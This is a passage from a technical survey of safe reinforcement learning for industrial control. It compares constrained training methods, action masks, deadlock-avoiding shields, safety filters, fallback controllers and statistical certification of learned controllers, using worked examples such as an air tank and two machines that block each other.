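A Lagrangian learner may break a limit many times before λ is high enough. Constrained policy optimisation, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. At each update, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. Among the changes that keep the estimated cost within the budget and alter the action probabilities by no more than a set amount, δ, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. If no such change exists, it uses that update only to reduce the cost. In the example, a learner that starts by running fast 20% of the time would raise this share in small steps to 50%, so it could find the 8.5 policy without overshooting.

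The theory behind the method limits how far one update can exceed the budget:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the learner can go from running fast 43% of the time to 50% in one update, which makes ε 0.0014. The formula then allows a breach rate of about 3%. Running fast all the time gives a rate of only 2%, so the guarantee rules out nothing here.

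In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. On simulated robots it kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian learner often overshot or undershot it. In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by also counting the predicted chance of a breach soon afterwards toward the cost.

Both methods can miss rare breaches because they rely on estimates from a limited number of simulated hours. A policy that always runs fast has a 13% chance of completing 100 hours without a breach. An update based on a sample without breaches would treat that policy as safe.

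### Limiting the worst weeks

Instead of the average cost, engineers can limit the conditional value at risk, here for the worst 5% of runs:

maximise J_R(π) subject to CVaR₅%(Z) ≤ d,

where Z is the total cost of a run. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the problem in this form.

In the example, suppose a run is a working week of 100 hours and breaches are independent. A plant that runs fast for 50 hours averages one breach a week, but 3.4 in the worst 5% of weeks. If the average for those worst weeks is limited to two, and the plant fixes its number of fast hours in advance, it can run fast for only 17 hours, and its earnings fall from 8.5 to 7.51 an hour. A policy that counts breaches could run fast for longer and slow down after the second. The limit makes bad weeks milder, but with 17 fast hours, 29% of weeks still have at least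 one breach.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) solves a problem of this kind with an adjustable weight like λ, so engineers again have to choose step sizes. They also need more simulation, because only 50 of every 1,000 simulated weeks fall in the worst 5%. However, Bloor and colleagues report that supply-chain policies trained with such a limit did much better in the worst cases, often with only a slight reduction in average profit.

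The choice of period also matters, since a good total for the year can include a few very costly days. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) applies conditional value at risk to the costs of individual periods over the long run, which controls how often costly periods occur and how severe they are. The method covers problems with a finite number of states and actions.

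### Safety while the network is learning

Bloor and colleagues also distinguish safety during training from safety in use. A breach during training harms nobody in a simulator, but it matters when a network continues to learn in the plant, for example to correct for errors in the simulator. Lagrangian training is designed to satisfy the limit only once it has converged. Constrained policy optimisation is designed to satisfy the limit approximately at every update, but each new policy can still cause breaches.

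In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) propose that a network should learn only from a behaviour policy that stays in safe states. This policy can be an existing controller with some randomness added, or a network that imitates safe records. It need not perform well, but it has to try enough different actions for the learner to find improvements. Training then keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy. The method depends on the behaviour policy being safe, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to ensure, and in practice they tolerate a small probability of unsafe states. The restriction can also reduce the reward. In the example, a learner trained only on the slow setting cannot learn that the fast one yields more.

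### Results in process control and scheduling

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* tests penalties on a simulated polymerisation reactor with several hard limits. The researchers trained 288 networks to control the reactor directly, with a high penalty for every breach. Only 58 of them finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those broke limits in less than 5% of the observed states. The best one broke limits in 1.54% of states, and its batches still took longer than those of a fixed recipe that broke none. The researchers then trained networks to choose only the recipe's parameters, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what temperature to aim for. These networks broke no limits in the test batches and finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe, on average. They were trained with the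 same kind of penalty as the first networks, so the improvement probably came from restricting them to a recipe that experts had designed.

Lagrangian training can also exceed its budget by a wide margin. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers for standard test systems to decide how long to wait between adjustments. With a budget that allowed breaking the limit 1% of the time, the best saved version for a pendulum broke it 8% of the time and the final version 43%. For a small drone, the figures were 35% and 59%. The pendulum results varied so much between training runs that some runs must have failed most of the time while others rarely did. The method worked better on a cart balancing a pole, where the best version almost never broke the limit but made adjustments about twice as often as a controller whose unsafe choices were overridden in operation.

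*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test on industrial problems. It compared eight constrained learning algorithms on problems that include maintenance, blending and production scheduling. A conventional solver can find the best solution to most of these problems while meeting every constraint, so the researchers could compare the networks' results with the best possible ones. The most successful, a Lagrangian algorithm, kept constraint violations within the set limit on five of eight problems. On three of those five, it also came within 35% of the best possible reward, which is a lenient standard for a factory.

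Maintenance scheduling for three compressors was among the successes, even with random machine failures. No algorithm reached the standard on blending or on either of the two production scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to scheduling constraints, because a slight change in an action can suddenly make a schedule infeasible, and the consequences may appear only several steps later. The cost estimates then fluctuate erratically, which makes λ fluctuate too.

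*Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports a similar problem in production scheduling. The standard learning methods in its comparison could not eliminate constraint violations or converge until the researchers added an action mask to remove forbidden choices. Even with the mask, Lagrangian training and constrained policy optimisation learned slowly and unsteadily.

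## The case for blocking unsafe actions during operation

The action mask in that last comparison worked whether or not the network had learned anything, because it removed the forbidden choices. Many control engineers would build the whole system on this principle. The network outputs an action, and a separate component either passes it to the machines or blocks it. That component is far simpler than the network, so engineers can check it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. They then do not need to understand the network or trust its training, because the component blocks dangerous actions.

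Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that such a guarantee does not depend on the network's inner workings. The work of building the component depends on the safety rules and a rough model of the plant, so its operators could retrain the network every month and keep the same protection. Reveliotis, in *A Theory of Sequential Resource Allocation Systems for Automation*, describes a similar arrangement for automated plants in general. A model of the plant lists the physically possible actions, a logical controller removes those that could cause trouble, and a second controller picks the most productive of the rest. A neural network would be the second controller.

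### Action masks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to apply a mask to the network's output. The software replaces the scores of forbidden actions with minus infinity and leaves the others unchanged. The usual formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Since exp(−∞) is zero, each forbidden action gets a probability of zero, and the network can never pick it.

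Suppose three jobs have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With η = 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the mask blocks the first job, the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%, and the ratio between them stays the same. In He and colleagues' system, waiting is always allowed, so the network always has an available action, even when it cannot start any job.

Engineers often derive masks from a Petri net, a model of the plant in which tokens stand for things such as parts and free machines. The tokens sit in "places", and an event can happen only if every place it draws from holds a token. Loading a machine, for example, takes one token from "job waiting" and one from "machine free". In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics*, Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues (2026) compute masks from conditions attached to such events, for a simulated workshop with shared tools and automated vehicles.

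A mask of this kind checks only whether an action is possible now. The appliance line's mask did not stop networks with a lot size of 10 from causing deadlocks, because each lot was possible when the network chose it.

Separate masks can also permit conflicting actions. He et al. use one network per production line, each with its own mask, so two networks may select the same machine at the same moment. Their simulator rejects the combination and penalises all the networks. In a real plant, some other component would have to resolve the conflict.

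### Two machines that block each other

The standard example of a harmless-looking sequence has two machines, M1 and M2, with no buffer between them. Type A jobs go from M1 to M2, and type B jobs go from M2 to M1. Both machines are free, and one job of each type is waiting.

The network loads the A job on M1, which the mask allows because M1 is free. It then loads the B job on M2, which is also free. When both machines finish, the A job needs M2 and the B job needs M1, but each machine still holds the other job. Neither job can move, and waiting does not help. The mistake was loading the B job, although that step looks fine if one considers only M2.

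In an ordinary workshop, somebody would clear the deadlock by lifting one of the parts out and putting it on a bench. Reveliotis notes that because workers could improvise like this, engineers long had no need to treat deadlock formally. In the 1990s, several companies tried to build highly automated cells and "lights-out" factories without a systematic way to prevent deadlocks, and these projects were expensive failures.

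The example plant used by He and colleagues has the same weakness. One job type goes from machine R1 to either R2 or R3 and then to R4, and the other goes from R4 to R3 to R1. A job of the first type on R3 and one of the second type on R4 block each other. If the first job had gone to R2, the second could have moved on to R3. The mask allows both routes whenever the machines are free, so the network has to learn which one to avoid. He and colleagues report that their compact model of the plant makes deadlocks less frequent, so some still occur.

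### Looking ahead

A shield is a component that uses a model of the plant to block any action after which the plant could no longer avoid a forbidden state. Of the two machines, M1 can be empty, hold an A job in its first step or hold a B job in its second. M2 can be empty, hold a B job in its first step or hold an A job in its second. The plant can reach eight of the nine combinations, and only one of these is a deadlock. The shield blocks the two actions that lead to it: loading a B job on M2 while M1 holds an A job in its first step, and loading an A job on M1 while M2 holds a B job in its first step.

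A Petri net can enforce the same rule with one extra place that holds a single token. Loading an A job on M1 or a B job on M2 takes the token, and the token returns when the job moves to its second machine, so at most one job can be in its first step at any time. Engineers call a component that forbids events this way a supervisor, and many supervisors consist of only a few such places.

In larger cells, deadlock can become unavoidable before any part is stuck. Reveliotis describes three workstations that each hold one part. One type of part visits them in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other in the order 3, 2, 1. Suppose workstation 1 holds a part of the first type and workstation 3 a part of the second. Either part can move to workstation 2, which is free, but then each part needs the workstation the other occupies, and neither can continue. The cell can reach 20 states. In five of them, a deadlock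 has happened or can no longer be avoided, and the supervisor keeps the cell within the other 15.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If it opened at 95 litres while nobody was drawing water, the total could reach 101 litres before the valve was allowed to close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 could drain away before the valve could open again. The rules and the model of the tank together have 602 states, few enough for a computer to examine them all.

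The shield can sit before the network and give it a list of safe actions, like an action mask that also accounts for later consequences. It can also sit after the network, where it passes on safe proposals and replaces unsafe ones, so engineers can add it to a finished network without retraining. For this second arrangement, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the network rank several actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

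Some events are outside the shield's control. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) explains that a supervisor can disable certain events but cannot force one to occur. For instance, it can stop a machine from starting a part but cannot stop a test from failing, so it has to act early enough to keep the process safe whichever uncontrollable events follow.

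Yang, Tan and Feng, in *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give an example of a production line with two machines in a row followed by a testing unit. A buffer for four parts stands before the second machine, and a buffer for two stands before the testing unit, which sends failed parts back to the first buffer for reworking. Each buffer has its own supervisor, which prevents it from overflowing. If both buffers are full, the first machine and the testing unit may not start because either could add a part to the first buffer, and the second machine may not start because the second buffer is full. The line then stops permanently, even though both supervisors have worked as intended. Preventing this requires a supervisor that covers the whole line.

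### The price of looking ahead

A supervisor for that whole line allows 72 states, and one for a workcell with five automated vehicles allows 4,406. Both numbers are manageable, but the number of states grows quickly as machines are added. If each machine is either empty or holds a part in one of two steps, m machines have up to 3ᵐ states, which is 27 for three machines and about 3.5 billion for 20.

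The alternative, checking only the state that the next action would lead to, can also be hard. Oriolo and Russo Russo (2024), in *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets*, study networks in which items follow fixed routes between places with limited room. Deciding whether a state is bound to end in deadlock is NP-hard when each place holds a single item, so no known method is fast in every large case. If every place has room for at least two, the problem becomes easy, because a state is then safe unless some items are already stuck. Adding a second slot at every station in a plant may therefore greatly reduce the computation needed.

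Plants can also use a test that needs less computation but sometimes rejects safe states. Banker's algorithm, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, looks for an order in which the jobs can finish one at a time. Each job may use the machines that are free, those it already holds and those that earlier jobs have released. If such an order exists, the state is safe. Otherwise the algorithm rejects it, even though the jobs might have been able to finish by moving in turns. Another quick test that Reveliotis discusses rejects four of the 15 safe states in the three-workstation cell. Two of these are the only safe states in which all three workstations hold a part, so under this test at least one workstation is always empty.

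*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes doing the calculation during operation instead of in advance. A controller often decides only at certain moments, so the shield can analyse the decisions that may come next in between. This would suit a plant in which each operation takes several minutes.

Where events are random, a shield may have to tolerate some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of each action in each state and produces a mask allowing only actions below a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. The calculation assumes the most cautious possible behaviour after the action, so the risk can add up over a long run, as it can with a chance constraint on each step.

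Even an ideal shield may reduce output. Suppose each step on M1 and M2 takes an hour. If A and B jobs alternate, the shield lets in only one job at a time, and ten jobs take 20 hours. If five A jobs go first and then five B jobs, both machines are busy most of the time, and the ten jobs take 12 hours. Neither sequence causes deadlock, so the shield allows both, and the network selects one. The network can learn to group the jobs if it trains with the shield in place.

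Some plants avoid the calculation by design. Reveliotis describes the overhead transport systems of chip plants, where all vehicles travel in the same direction around loops and so never meet head-on. But the vehicles travel much further than they need to and queue behind the slowest one. A shield would allow a more flexible layout, but it needs a model that somebody has to build and update.

### Correcting continuous settings

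A pressure or temperature setting has too many possible values for a list of allowed actions. A safety filter instead changes the proposed setting by the smallest amount that keeps the plant within its limits. One common type, the barrier filter, limits how fast the plant may use up its safety margin. If h is the present margin, u_net the network's proposal and u the setting that the plant receives, the filter solves

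minimise (u − u_net)² subject to h_next ≥ (1 − κ)h,

where h_next is the margin that the plant model predicts after one step with setting u, and κ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use.

For example, an air tank with a limit of 8 bar and a current pressure of 7.5 bar has a margin of 0.5 bar. With κ = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth, or 0.1 bar, in the next step. If the network proposes a setting that would raise the pressure by 0.3 bar, the filter cuts the rise to 0.1 bar. In the step after that, the margin is 0.4 bar and the largest permitted rise is 0.08 bar. If the network keeps proposing rises of 0.3 bar, the pressure is about 7.95 bar after ten steps and never reaches 8. At 6 bar, the filter would have allowed the full rise of 0.3 bar, because a fifth of the 2 bar margin is 0.4 bar.

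The value of κ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 7.5 bar, κ = 1 would let the pressure jump to 8 bar in one step. With κ = 0.05, the filter would allow a rise of only 0.025 bar in that step, and would slow the plant down even at pressures that nobody considers dangerous.

Engineers can also train a filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that takes the system's state and the setting proposed by any other controller, and returns a corrected setting. Its reward includes a penalty for the squared size of the correction and a bonus for leaving the proposal almost unchanged. Such a filter does not need an explicit plant model, but it adds a second learned component that engineers must verify.

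### Backup plans, fallback controllers and interlocks

The barrier filter in the example checks only one step ahead, which is too short for some processes. Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 200 degrees. Full cooling takes three minutes to have any effect, and until then the temperature can rise by 2 degrees a minute. Even if full cooling starts at 195 degrees, the temperature may reach 201 before the cooling works. A filter that checks one minute ahead would not intervene at 195 degrees, because it would predict a temperature of at most 197.

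A predictive filter solves this by planning several steps ahead. At each step, it looks for a sequence of settings that starts as close as possible to the network's proposal, stays within the limits throughout and ends in a state that a conventional controller can hold. The plant receives only the first setting, and the filter repeats the calculation at the next step. If no safe sequence exists for the network's next proposal, the filter continues with the rest of the previous sequence. The plant therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, provided the filter's model of the plant is right. In the reactor, the filter would start full cooling at 194 degrees at the latest.

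The method is closely related to model predictive control, and some designs use a predictive controller as the lower level. Bloor and colleagues describe their own system, in which a learned policy sets economically favourable targets. A predictive controller below it pursues those targets while keeping the process within its limits, so the policy network never operates a valve directly.

A fallback controller temporarily replaces the network. In the air tank, a plain PID controller could take over if the pressure exceeds 7.9 bar, a sensor fails or the network's output arrives late. Switching back needs a stricter condition, such as a pressure below 7.6 bar for ten minutes, or control might pass back and forth every few seconds. For dispatching, the fallback can be a fixed rule such as "earliest due date first", but it still needs the shield because it is as likely as a network to load both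 jobs in the two-machine example.

Blocking unsafe actions is easier if the system has a state in which it can safely stay. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters on a simulated car, which can always stop. One filter used a learned estimate of whether the present state was safe, which greatly reduced violations but did not guarantee safety. The other simulated what would happen if the backup behaviour took over, and it had no violations. A conveyor can also stop safely, but switching off the pumps of a reactor that produces its own heat may increase the danger, so the reactor's fallback controller has to keep working.

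Hard-wired interlocks are the last layer and usually the oldest. A pressure switch can cut the compressor's power through its own circuit, and a relief valve can open by spring force, both without software. Interlocks also protect against faults that affect all the layers above them. If the main pressure sensor reads 0.4 bar too low, the network, the filter and the fallback controller may all act on the wrong value, while a switch with its own sensor still works. But interlocks usually stop the process, which may spoil the batch, so plants need the upper layers to make such stops rare. A pressure switch also cannot detect a deadlock or a neglected order.

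### Results in simulation

He and colleagues tested their masked networks on 36 scheduling problems in which orders arrived or were cancelled and machines broke down. The networks had the shortest average production time on all of them. On the first 20 problems, they beat the rule "shortest processing time first" by 8% on average and "first in, first out" by 11%. Each decision took less than half a second. In a separate test of different rewards, every version of the networks completed its jobs by the end of training, so they had learned to avoid deadlock, which the mask alone did not ensure. He and colleagues do not report how often the mask removed the job that a network would otherwise have chosen.

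Lassoued and colleagues report that their masked network matched conventional methods on small problems and beat them on large ones, with about a tenth of the computing time. This is good evidence that masks are compatible with high output. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the masks mainly removed actions that the workshop could not have carried out anyway.

Zielinski (2021), in *Flexible Control of Discrete Event Systems using Environment Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, combined a supervisor with a learned policy for a model of an automotive plant. Performance was about nine times that of "non-intelligent" decisions. That baseline is easy to beat, but the size of the difference shows how much performance can depend on the choices a supervisor permits, so a plant that never breaks a rule may still produce very little.

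Yang and colleagues tried to learn the supervisor to avoid an exhaustive search. On the line with the testing unit, the learned supervisor allowed all 72 states that the exact one allows. In the vehicle system, it allowed 3,558 of 4,406, compared with 481 for their earlier method. However, a single threshold determines how permissive the supervisor is, and in the vehicle system any value above 0.32 led to deadlocks, so someone still has to check the finished system to find a value that works.

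The clearest figures on breaches come from a standard test in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the same learning algorithm with and without a barrier filter. Without the filter, the controller was outside its limits in 23% of steps. With the filter, it had no breaches, and its reward was practically the same (88.6 against 88.5). Penalising breaches was much less effective than filtering. The controller was still outside its limits in 22% of steps and earned an average reward of only 54.4, with large differences between training runs. However, a cart is a far simpler system than a furnace, and each result comes from only three training runs.

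That study also measures the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changes the proposal by more than a small amount. A plant should record this too. The network is running the process if the filter corrects 1% of proposals, but at 60% the filter is mostly running it, even though it is designed to find the nearest safe setting rather than the most productive one.

### When the plant model is wrong

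Critics object that a shield or filter is only as good as its model of the plant. In the cart study and its other test systems, the filter's performance depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. In the air tank, even a small error can make the filter fail. Suppose the pressure rises by 0.02 bar more in each step than the model predicts, perhaps because a valve leaks. If the network always raises the pressure as much as the filter allows, the pressure passes 8 bar at the ninth step and settles at 8.1 bar.

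Breakdowns can invalidate a model more abruptly. In *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System*, Bagheri, Aghaazizi and Doustmohammadi (2024) note that the failure of a robot or machine can cause a deadlock, because a part waiting for the broken machine occupies another machine that other parts need. Their supervisor therefore includes such failures in its Petri net and reserves resources accordingly. Rebuilding a plant causes a similar problem. Müller, Reggelin and colleagues (2022) argue that rule-based methods for preventing deadlocks in logistics adapt poorly to layout changes and become impractical in large systems. They propose training a neural network to handle deadlocks instead, but this would give the opaque component a task that the shield is meant to take over.

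In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) complain more generally that safe learning methods often need a lot of prior knowledge, an accurate plant model or heavy computation. A plant with such a model might do just as well with model predictive control and no neural network.

Supporters reply that a shield needs much less knowledge than an optimiser. In the water tank, nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the network can learn this by trial and error. The shield needs only upper and lower bounds on the flow. If engineers are unsure whether the valve really lets in at most 2 litres a second, they can assume 3 and forbid opening it above 90 litres instead of 93. They would lose a little of the tank's capacity but not need a better model. The air tank's filter can allow for an error of 0.02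 bar per step by permitting a predicted rise of only 0.08 bar at 7.5 bar. The real rise is then at most 0.1 bar, so the pressure never passes the limit.

This works for errors whose size somebody can bound. For other errors, Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee lapses, because it covers only plants that behave as the model allows. But a departure from the model also shows that the model is wrong. If the water level rises by 4 litres in a second when the model allows at most 2, the control system can raise an alarm and switch to the fallback controller without knowing the cause.

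Even with a correct model, a shield enforces only the rules that engineers have written. The shield for the two machines would let a B job wait forever while A jobs pass through, because its only rule concerns deadlock. Engineers could add a rule that no job may wait longer than eight hours, and the shield would then have to stop admitting A jobs early enough to meet that limit. But engineers have to foresee the problem before they can write the rule, and each additional rule increases the number of states that the shield must examine.

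### A policy that relies on its filter

A network that trains behind a filter may never learn to behave safely. In the air tank at 7.5 bar, the filter reduces a proposed rise of 0.3 bar to 0.1 bar, and it does the same to a proposed rise of 3 bar. If the reward depends only on what happens in the tank, both proposals receive the same reward, so training does not favour the smaller one. Nobody notices the problem until a technician bypasses the filter during maintenance, when the first proposal would take the pressure to 7.8 bar and the second to 10.5 bar.

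Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of training a network when a shield replaces its unsafe actions with safe ones. If an unsafe proposal receives the reward of the safe action that replaced it, the best policy can include unsafe proposals. If it receives a penalty instead, the network learns to avoid such proposals but is not guaranteed to avoid them all. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

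This settles the matter for many control engineers, because they never intended to remove the shield. They would treat it as a permanent part of the plant, like a relief valve, and switch off the network's output whenever the shield is out of service. A penalty for corrections is still useful as a second precaution. If it grows with the square of the correction, the proposal of 0.3 bar incurs a penalty of 0.04 units and the proposal of 3 bar incurs 8.41, so training strongly favours proposals that need little correction. The size of this penalty matters less than in training without a shield, because a badly chosen one no longer lets the pressure exceed the limit.

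Engineers can measure how much the network depends on the filter by running the trained network in the simulator with the filter switched off. If breaches rise from zero to one in 10,000 steps, the plant has two fairly good layers of protection. If they rise to one in five steps, the filter is the only layer, and a fault in it becomes as serious as a fault in the network.

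## The case for testing and certification before use

Engineers can also use breach counts from a simulator to decide whether a network should control the plant at all. Advocates of this approach want evidence of how a network behaves under stated conditions, and they accept that its inner workings stay opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. Engineers can also apply the same tests to any controller, so they can run a network, a decision tree and a PID controller through the same simulated month and compare the results.

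### What clean tests prove

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of simulated weeks, and the weeks are independent. The chance that n weeks pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A policy with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through n tests without a failure. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

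After 3,000 simulated weeks without a failure, or almost 58 years of production, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% a week. The probability of at least one failure in a year could therefore be as high as 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%. If a company installs the same policy in ten plants, the probability across all of them could be as high as 41%. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't establish that.

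Engineers can lower the bound to 0.1% a year by simulating about 156,000 weeks without a failure. If each week takes a minute to simulate, 100 processors can finish in about a day, whereas the same test on a real plant would take 3,000 years.

The weeks also have to be independent samples of what the plant will face. If all 3,000 runs use the same six weeks of demand and only the breakdowns differ, they reveal little about a seventh week. A run also counts as clean if it passes the programmed checks, even though it can have gone wrong in a way they don't cover.

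Testing many policies also weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A policy that fails in 0.1% of weeks has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 weeks of testing without a failure. If a team trains 20 such policies and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The usual remedy is to set aside test runs that nobody uses during development and run the final policy on them once, so a plant that retrains its network every month needs new test runs every month.

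### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If a deadlock happens only when a breakdown coincides with an unusual mix of orders, say in one week out of 10,000, then a test of 3,000 random weeks has a 74% chance of missing it.

A search program instead uses the result of each run to choose the next. The simulator measures how close the run came to failure, for example by the smallest amount of free room in the buffer. If the free room shrinks from six places to two as the breakdown moves later in the shift, the program tries a still later breakdown. This works well when runs similar to a failing one are near misses, but the results can't guide the search to a failure that appears without warning.

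A search yields examples of failure but no failure rate. If 40 of 200 runs end in deadlock, engineers can't infer a 20% rate in the plant, because the program was looking for deadlocks. They can sometimes correct for this. If they deliberately made breakdowns 100 times as likely as in reality, and sampled everything else normally, each run with a breakdown should count for a hundredth of its usual weight. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The policy might be safe or the search might have been poor, and there is no equivalent of the 3/n rule to bound the failure rate.

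### From a search to a decision

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for failures with a statistical guarantee. For a trained process controller, the method returns one of three decisions: deploy it, refuse it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. It starts from a "deployment contract", which specifies how likely various operating conditions are, how often the trained controller may fail under them, and which controller serves as the fallback. The permitted failure rate in the paper's tests is 5%.

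The conditions consist of a few stress parameters, such as sensor noise, delay in the actuators and drift. For any combination x of these, a simulated run gives the policy a score:

f(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3 CVaR + 0.2 t/H).

Here v is the rate of limit violations, CVaR is the conditional value at risk for the worst 5%, and t/H is the recovery time as a share of the run. The policy fails under conditions x if the score is below 0.8.

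After 50 initial runs, a surrogate model (a Gaussian process) estimates the score for conditions that nobody has simulated, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The program picks the next conditions by maximising

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + 2σ(x) + γw(x),

where μ is the estimated score, σ its uncertainty and w how common the conditions are under the contract. The first term favours conditions near the boundary between passing and failing. Suppose two sets of conditions are equally common, one with an estimate of 0.95 ± 0.02 and the other with 0.82 ± 0.05. Leaving aside the scaling of the terms, the first gets −0.11 from the first two terms and the second gets 0.08, so the program simulates the second. The weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search, and w can be as high as 5, so in the later stages the last term can outweigh the other two. The program may then prefer common conditions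 to those near the boundary.

A small neural network, the certifier, turns a summary of the search into a risk estimate p̂ between 0 and 1. The certifier is itself opaque and can be wrong, so the next step measures its errors on 500 other policies. Simulation under the contract shows which of these are unsafe, meaning that they fail in more than 5% of conditions. The certifier's error is 1 − p̂ for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The method sorts the 500 errors and takes the 451st smallest as a safety margin q. This technique is called conformal risk control. The decision is then:

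- deploy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05;
- refuse if p̂ is above 0.05;
- abstain otherwise.

With a margin of 0.02, a policy with an estimated risk of 0.01 goes into use, one with 0.04 leads to abstention, and one with 0.2 is refused.

Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. The share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method approves 50 policies out of 100, ten of those 50 can be unsafe, or 20%. And if fewer than a tenth of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero, so the margin is zero too. The guarantee still holds, but approving every policy would also satisfy it.

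### How well the certificate works

The researchers tested the method on a paper mill simulator with 18 sensors and three actuators, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 types of disturbance. The table gives averages over the two.

| Method | Unsafe share of approved policies | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
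| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Adaptive stress testing (a failure search) | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |

The second column of figures includes refusals as well as approvals. On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, 5.1% of approved policies were unsafe, against 3.7% for the paper mill. DEPLOY-RL's advantage is also smaller against its closest competitor, an older boundary search. When the researchers adjusted all the methods to decide 85% of cases, DEPLOY-RL wrongly approved 4.8% and the boundary search 7.2%, with 152 and 185 simulated runs per policy respectively. Abstention prevented the most wrong approvals. Their share rose to 16.4% without abstention, 12.0% without the targeted search and 8.2% without the weighting by the contract.

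The fallback in these tests, robust model predictive control, failed the criterion more often than the approved networks did. Using it instead of a network is therefore not a safe choice by that criterion, though plant operators will usually know their existing controller's weaknesses better than a network's.

A run counts as safe here if its score, 0.5v + 0.3 CVaR + 0.2 t/H, is at most 0.2. If the last two terms are zero, v can be as high as 40%, which in the paper mill would be 192 minutes of an eight-hour run outside the limits. The CVaR term may be much stricter, but Jang and colleagues do not specify which loss it measures. If it measures breaches per step, the worst 5% of steps are all breaches once v reaches 5%, and that term alone is then 0.3. A run could then pass only with v up to about 3%, or 15 minutes. Slow recovery can never fail a run by itself, because its term cannot exceed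 0.2. A safe policy may also fail in up to 5% of conditions. Such a certificate may be adequate for the moisture of paper, where a breach means some scrap, but it would not be adequate for a reactor with a hard temperature limit.

The proof also assumes that the policy under test comes from the same source as the 500 calibration policies, which were produced by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. A plant that trains 50 networks and submits only the one with the highest reward breaks this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the possible violations. The share of wrong approvals also rose when actual conditions differed from the contract, to 7.2% with a 10% shift and 19.4% with a 30% shift. With continued recalibration, the figure for the 30% shift was 9.2%. All of these tests ran in simulators, and they don't show whether the simulators match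 real plants.

The figure of 152 runs per policy leaves out the calibration. If each of the 500 policies needs 500 runs, which Jang and colleagues consider enough, calibration takes 250,000 runs. An engineer who only wants to know whether one policy fails less than 5% of the time can test it more simply. By the 3/n rule, 60 runs without a failure are enough, if their conditions are drawn at random from the contract. To avoid rejecting too many good policies, the engineer could use 152 random runs and accept up to two failures. A policy that fails 5% of the time would pass less than 2% of such tests, while one that fails 1% of the time would pass about four out of five. Search is more useful when the tolerable failure rate is far below 5%, or when engineers want to know where a policy fails so that they can retrain it or hand those conditions to another controller.

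### Proofs about networks

Tests cover only the states reached during the runs, whereas formal verification covers every state in a defined region. An engineer defines the region by setting a range for each input, then states a condition that the output must meet. The software proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

A tiny invented network shows how. It sets a compressor's output u, as a share of the maximum, from the pressure x, measured in bar above 7:

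h₁ = max(0, x − 0.2), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.6), u = 1 − 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

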